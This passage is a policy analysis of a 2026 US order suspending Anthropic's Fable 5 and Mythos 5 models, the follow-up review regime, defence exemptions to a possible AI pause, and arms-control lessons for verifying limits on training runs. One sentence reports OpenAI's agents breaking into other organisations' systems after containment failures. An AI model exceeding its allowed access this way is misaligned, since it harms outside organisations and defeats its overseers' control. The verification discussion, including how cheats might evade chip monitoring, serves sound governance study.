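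These doubts did not delay compliance. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later. A company facing criminal penalties will usually obey first and argue afterwards, so an emergency order can work even if its legal basis is weak. A pause intended to last years would need a stronger legal basis, because the courts would have time to rule on it.

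### Why everyone lost access

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Accounts of the deadline conflict. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, whereas The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the letter. An administration official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model.

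The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. According to Mondaq, it later changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect information about users' citizenship. Any pause that let only some people use a model would have the same problem. If a law exempted hospitals, for example, developers would probably cut them off too unless they had a reliable way to identify hospitals before the law took effect.

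The order was easy to enforce because one company controlled both models and ran them on servers it could switch off. Commerce officials knew whom to write to and didn't have to enter a data centre. Any customer could confirm that the models had stopped responding. Checking the rule on foreign employees would have been harder, because an inspector would have needed Anthropic's access logs and staff records.

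### What the order left alone

Anthropic could continue to train models, including successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two it had switched off. The letter may have slowed this work slightly, because foreign researchers now needed a licence to handle the two models' weights. American staff could still use both models inside the company, including to help develop new ones.

The order also did not affect Anthropic's other models or those of its competitors. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders would ask. An administration official responded to Axios that no other model had reached the standard set by Mythos. If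 Anthropic was right, the ban removed little danger and cut defenders off from the model. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have heard mainly one side of the technical argument.

Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept Mythos Preview, the model's first release, according to Outlook Business, which cites Bloomberg. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join Project Glasswing, learned that it would not get access.

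The order did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A similar order would be very hard to apply to them because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds the practical problem that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication.

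### Whether government users kept access

The letter restricted foreign nationals, not American officials, but the officials could still lose access when Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of its two anonymous sources thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. Separately, a US official told a journalist at The Economist that the NSA teams who test the government's networks had lost the model because their access came through Project Glasswing.

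This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the government had not arranged to keep its own access to Mythos 5 before it acted. Agencies that depend on a model hosted by a company can lose access when everyone else does. A government planning a longer use ban would probably secure its own copy first, and outsiders might never find out.

The interruption was short for at least some agencies. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. Reddie, citing the news site Semafor, reports that the partners included government agencies and large companies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

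### How Anthropic got its models back

The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The public regained access to Fable 5, but only vetted American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Access was much the same as before the order.

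Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. He did not explain how those risks had changed. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter of 26 June also mentioned a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details.

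Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The government presumably settled for less, but the public does not know what Anthropic had to demonstrate. Without that information, critics cannot judge whether the ban was lifted too early, and another developer facing a ban would not know in advance how to get it lifted.

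### A voluntary review with a classified test

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a system for reviewing powerful models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

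Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

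The review covers much less than a pause would. It tests only for cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous in another way could fall outside it. It does not limit training. The 30 days run before release to outside partners, and by then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

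The order specifies that its section on model releases does not authorise a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require one. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, taking part in a voluntary review did not protect Anthropic from a compulsory order three days after launch.

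The Anthropic order gave other developers a reason to comply with government requests. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". That description is fair as long as companies believe that refusing a request could lead to another letter.

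### What outsiders cannot check

The administration still had not published the framework by 13 October, more than two months after the deadline, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It was unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The text of the executive order does not exempt open-weight models. If such an exemption exists, it is in the unpublished framework, where outsiders cannot confirm its terms. An exemption would make some sense, because there is little point in releasing a model in stages to trusted partners if anyone will be able to download it. But the government can still test an open-weight model before publication, which is the last chance to stop its release. A complete exemption would let a developer avoid review by choosing the kind of release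 that is hardest to reverse.

There are good reasons to keep the cyber test itself secret, since a published test could show attackers which techniques worked and developers could train their models to do badly on it. These reasons don't apply to the procedures, so the government could publish the deadlines, the categories of model covered and the number of reviews completed without revealing any test questions. An independent body with security clearance could then check whether officials had treated similar models alike.

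Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the government applies the test to its own models. The framework is for AI developers, and the order does not expressly require an agency to submit a model that it has trained or modified. Even if the NSA already tests models used on classified systems, it would be judging whether a model is dangerous while wanting to use it, and the public would not see that judgment or the decision to use the model.

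Members of Congress have criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026). Anthropic complained about the June letter, but it wants Congress to create a power to block unsafe releases under clear, public rules based on technical evidence.

### Would defence programmes accept a pause?

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out using them to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. After the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its models from military use and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the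 label in two courts. A judge in one case temporarily blocked it, but an appeals court in the other refused to suspend it. The litigation was continuing in July.

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, used Mythos in April despite the ban, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). This suggests that security agencies will look for ways around a restriction, even one from their own government, when a model is useful enough to them.

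Under the phrase "any lawful purpose", the Pentagon accepts that the law can limit its use of AI but objects to a supplier adding further limits. If Congress banned a kind of training, the contract would not permit it. The Pentagon also has its own rules, including a directive that requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over autonomous weapons, but its leaders can waive parts of that directive's review process in urgent cases. The department would give up more under a statutory pause, because it could not waive the pause itself.

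However, on 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which aims to accelerate the development and use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells security agencies to work with AI companies so that agency staff can make wide use of the best frontier models. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and lawful. These conditions cover how agencies use AI and don't imply any willingness to stop building more capable models.

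A pause that stopped training but let existing models run could be compatible with part of this policy. Analysts and network defenders could keep the tools they already had, but they would not get the better models they expected later. Defence officials would probably object less to a short pause than to one that continued while a rival's models improved.

### The argument over exempting defence

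The administration has not proposed a pause, but its other policies suggest how it would probably argue for exempting defence. Executive Order 14409 names "global AI dominance" as an aim and treats advanced AI as necessary for protecting government networks. Lutnick justified the June order by citing the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use Anthropic's models. An official who believes this will also want American forces to have models at least as good as their adversaries'. If China kept training in secret while the United States stopped, the American military might not discover that it had fallen behind until it was too late to catch up.

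The need to defend against cyberattacks gives this argument some urgency. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. A security agency that could not develop new models might be unable to test its networks against the newest attacks. A defence exemption might also help a pause become law, since Congress could reject a pause without one.

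The main argument against an exemption for classified research is that other governments would want one too. Chinese officials could not see what an exempt American programme was doing, and would have good reason to assume it was training the most powerful models it could. The pause would then stop commercial developers in both countries while the most secretive and least accountable programmes continued.

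An exemption would also be hard to confine to government laboratories, because a defence programme would need the researchers, code and data centres of private developers. A company could move its best staff to a classified contract and continue much of its earlier work. An exemption covering only 5 percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could allow a contractor to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 34 days at 40 percent of peak speed. A run of that size is ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

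Companies would have a strong financial reason to seek such contracts, because a pause would leave them with expensive chips and fewer products to sell. Those that accepted the Pentagon's terms could keep their research teams together and would have an advantage when the pause ended. Others might press for a wider exemption or an early end to the pause to avoid falling behind.

Security clearances do not make a dangerous model safer. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems after containment failures that a military laboratory could repeat. The laboratory might be better isolated from the internet, but fewer outsiders could notice a mistake or insist on a correction.

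Congress could reduce these risks with a narrower exemption that lets defence agencies run existing models and test their security, but requires specific approval for any new training run above the threshold. Cleared inspectors could count the chips and report to the congressional intelligence committees. This might prevent a contractor from using a defence project as cover for commercial research, but it would do little to reassure China, which would have to trust inspectors chosen by its rival.

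The United States and China have agreed on at least one limit on military AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise doesn't require either government to slow its research or let the other check its compliance, whereas a ban on military training runs would require both governments to do both.

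## Arms-control treaties that left secret work outside or unchecked

Governments have tried before to limit military work they wanted to keep secret. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most nuclear tests but left out underground ones, because they could not agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but created no inspection body. Secrecy does not always rule out inspection, however. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories.

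### Three inspections or seven

Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1958. Other countries could detect explosions in the air or the sea fairly easily, but a deep underground explosion sent out only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union.

The two sides bargained for years over the number of visits. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that in 1961 Washington wanted 20 a year and Moscow offered three. Late that year the Soviet government withdrew its offer and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments. By the end of 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington had reduced its demand to between eight and ten, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three.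 Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the American figure in early 1963 as seven. President Kennedy would consider six or even five, as Burr and Montford show in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), but Khrushchev would not go above three.

Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy, and wrote in his memoirs that if they had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, because American officials saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

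A rough calculation shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified tremors of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, that three of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three visits would then have had a 62 percent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven visits a 95 percent chance. A 62 percent chance might have been enough to deter a government that feared exposure. But a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, where conservative Republicans wanted an ironclad system. Smaller tests might also have escaped notice.

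### Why seismology could not settle the argument

Seismologists had almost no data when experts from both sides first met in July 1958, because only one fully contained underground nuclear test had ever taken place, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT). In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

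Part of the error came from the formula for converting the strength of a tremor into the size of a bomb. American experts used

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. In 1960 they proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which they took to mean about 19 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, however, the relation later turned out to be closer to m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, so the same magnitude corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons. The limit would have restricted Soviet tests far more than its authors realised.

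Some early experiments raised further doubts about seismic monitoring. In 1961 American scientists set off a nuclear device about 350 metres below New Mexico, but seismic readings put it at a depth of about 130 kilometres. Under Moscow's proposed inspection rules, the blast would have counted as an earthquake, so nobody could have visited the site.

Critics also found a way to cheat. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling, might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Decoupling was also difficult. American engineers expected a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tonnes to cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction. Opponents of a ban could still assume the conditions most favourable to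 a cheat, while supporters could stress the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. As Daley argues, the science narrowed the range of reasonable answers but could not settle how much risk a government should accept.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but did not provide for inspections. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Kennedy administration agreed to continue a large underground test programme. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but barely slowed the development of nuclear weapons.

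By the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard Washington had demanded in 1963, helped by a large increase in research funding. But underground testing was routine by then, and no treaty banned it completely until 1996. If an AI pause exempted classified training because nobody could yet verify it, the exemption might also outlast the technical problem, since the agencies and contractors that relied on it would want to keep it.

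### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", above ground or below, but it does not forbid research on nuclear weapons. Laboratories may simulate explosions on computers. They may also run subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with ordinary explosives but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction (one in which each round of splitting atoms sets off another at least as large).

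The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) does not define "explosion". The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which prohibits any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Daryl Kimball maintains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that Russia, China, Britain and France understand the treaty the same way. But the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that Russia and China may consider small chain reactions lawful if the blast is not too big.

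During the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran about 35 experiments with tiny chain reactions. The United States government did not count these as nuclear tests. Such experiments can help designers check that a weapon is safe, and other countries have little chance of detecting them.

### The accusations of 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, claimed that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. According to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor and that he saw "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion. China called the accusation "outright lies". The US has also accused Russia of very small tests, which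 Russia denies.

The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), confirmed that its instruments had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. But its network can reliably identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause. If the formula for the Soviet test site applied to China's, a tremor of magnitude 2.75 would correspond to about five tonnes, or 50 tonnes if a cavity reduced the apparent yield by nine-tenths. These figures are only rough, because seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions at a different site.

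The Chinese and US governments have both claimed more than this evidence supports. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the monitoring organisation as if it had cleared China, when the organisation had only failed to identify a test. Lewis found no sign of an explosion in the public seismic data. US intelligence agencies may have other evidence, but the US government has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

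Inspectors could examine the site if the treaty were in force, but 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The three governments in these disputes account for three of the nine. The United States and China never ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The ban on testing has weakened but not collapsed. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests and already conducts many kinds that involve no nuclear explosion, so it was unclear what the order meant. Yeaw said in February that the United States was ready for low-yield tests but gave no date. In October, Kimball found no state openly violating the treaty. In November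 a Russian diplomat warned that Moscow would respond in proportion to any test (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026).

The United States has tried to improve verification. American scientists blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The Trump administration was also pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites in October (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). But when Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in November, the three leaders promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks and set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

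### A weapons ban without inspectors

Whether work is legal under the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose even more than it does under the test ban. Article I prohibits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to prepare an attack. The convention sets no maximum quantities. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

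The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time the convention opened for signature. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons laboratory but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, and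 an American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Later that year Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. Foreign experts entered several of the supposedly civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. The programme had lasted almost two decades under a treaty that banned it, and the best evidence came from an accident and a defector. A secret AI project would be easier to notice because it would need far more electricity than this programme did, but it might need far fewer people, which would make a defection less likely.

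### The failed protocol and secret biodefence

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to a random selection of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and biodefence work without catching a determined cheat.

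Both concerns were reasonable, because inspectors can tell little about a biological site's purpose by looking at it. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, in a building that may also contain valuable commercial processes. An inspector who looked closely enough to rule out a weapon would probably see those processes too. But the administration proposed no inspection system to replace the draft, and the convention still has none.

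Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs in it. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and used it to produce harmless relatives of anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax, developed by Russian scientists, that might defeat the American vaccine.

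Supporters argued that the United States could not defend itself against weapons it did not understand. This argument is strong for the anthrax strain, because the convention allows work on germs for protective purposes. It is weaker for the bomblet, because a separate paragraph of Article I bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes and makes no exception for protective work. The government's lawyers could reply that a copy built for defensive tests was not designed for hostile use. But if Washington had found the same device in a hostile country, it would probably have treated the device as evidence of a violation.

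The same problem would arise if an AI pause allowed "defensive" training. A military laboratory might train a model to attack computer networks to test its own defences, and a rival would have no way to know whether the model was only for defence. The US rules on dangerous virus research, by contrast, apply to a laboratory's work whether or not its purpose is defensive.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

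The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Parts of the two missiles looked very similar.

Thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah.

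Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty stayed outside the missile factory. They could patrol its perimeter, measure any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, X-ray part of a missile in its canister, and have a few canisters opened each year. These checks were enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 without revealing how the factory built either. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile in the banned range, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

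### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, lets inspectors enter facilities but allows the host to protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing every room, or admit only one inspector to a particular area. It may also limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals on the convention's lists. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides does not violate the convention.

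Member states have accepted thousands of routine inspections under the convention, including at military sites where they stored or destroyed declared weapons. But they have been much less willing to accuse one another, and none requested a challenge inspection of an undeclared site in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend that an AI treaty let suspicious computing data trigger an inspection automatically. No state would then have to accuse another, although a powerful state could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

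### Applying these methods to a classified AI cluster

Some of these methods would work at a military data centre without inspectors needing to know what the military was using the chips for. Inspectors at the gate could count the chips going in and check that none came out. Under managed access, they could visit rooms chosen at random, confirm the number of chips and look for undeclared cables, while the host covered its screens and labels.

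The Votkinsk method would miss a trained model, which someone can carry out on a drive in a pocket. Managed access has a different limitation, because a chemical inspector can work with the host's computers switched off, but an AI inspector needs to know what those computers have been doing.

Chips that report on their own use might fill this gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. The processor would monitor whether the chip's work follows an agreed rule, such as a maximum size for training runs. It could then produce a very short statement confirming that the chip had complied.

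The processor would sign the statement with a secret digital key that never leaves the case. A foreign inspector with the matching public key could confirm which device produced the statement and that nobody had altered it. In a military data centre with no outside connection, staff could copy the statement onto paper or a disc and carry it out. It would be short enough for them to check every character for leaked information first. The method resembles a chemical test that shows only whether a listed substance is present.

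If the hardware worked as claimed and the rule was well written, these statements would show that none of the declared chips had been used in a forbidden training run, without revealing the model, its data or its military purpose. They could make a limit on the size of training runs enforceable at sites where a government would never let a foreigner read the code. They would be less useful for enforcing a ban on research, because the processor would need a precise rule for recognising a forbidden method.

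Neither side would trust a processor designed by the other. Many experts suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard, and a government could hide a similar flaw in a chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification and put both in every device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply a protective case, with one case inside the other.

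International inspectors would supervise manufacture and test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance would fall to 10 percent if the cheat had altered just 100, and 100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under ten months. Aarne and Petrie would therefore assign devices to buyers at random, so that a cheat could not easily collect the altered ones.

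Replacing the AI chips already in use would take years. Until then, a military data centre could show its compliant chips to inspectors and do its forbidden work on old ones.

Signed statements also cannot prove that no other data centre exists. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even if every declared site kept the rules, states could still race each other in "wholly secret facilities". A government might report some chips as lost and move them to such a site. Finding it would require supply records and spies, as under any other system.

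One possible answer is to build chips that block forbidden work even if somebody steals or hides them. These would protect against diversion better than chips that only report their use. But a defence ministry might not accept them, because a flaw in the device or a dispute over the rules could disable its computers in a crisis.

Daley warns that even minimal statements might, over time, show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and power data. Sites could hide some of this by reporting on a fixed schedule whether or not anything had happened. But better analysis might later extract secrets from statements that seemed harmless at the time. Daley considers it unproven that monitoring can separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when the opponent is a major state.

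### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and nobody can block the signal. A large AI training run gives off heat, but a developer can make it less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer, and a new algorithm leaves no physical trace. The nuclear test ban also became steadily easier to verify, because instruments improved while a one-kiloton explosion in the same rock still makes the same tremor as it did in 1963. A given AI capability needs less computation every year, so cheating on an AI pause would get easier unless inspectors' instruments improved quickly.

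The same AI chips serve civilian and military users, so finding 10,000 of them in a data centre is not evidence of a violation in the way that finding sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, would be. In this respect AI is closer to biology than to missiles or nuclear tests. But large data centres are easier to find than small biological laboratories, so limits on large training runs look more practical than biological inspections did in 2001.

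Late detection would also do more damage with AI than with nuclear testing. One secret nuclear test does not give a country an arsenal, so its rivals have time to respond. But if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after it has finished, the model already exists and its owner may have copied it. Inspectors would have to detect the run while it is under way, which requires continuous monitoring or very fast access.

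Keeping inspectors up to date would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Higher salaries might help, but inspectors could still leave to work for the companies they had inspected.

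The hardest difference to overcome may be what each side hopes to gain. Some nuclear agreements lasted partly because both superpowers accepted that neither could escape destruction in a war. A government that believes a short lead in AI could give it a lasting advantage over every rival has much less reason to let inspectors in. Daley argues that if a government doubts any lead would last, it may value early warning of a rival's progress enough to accept some monitoring of its own work.
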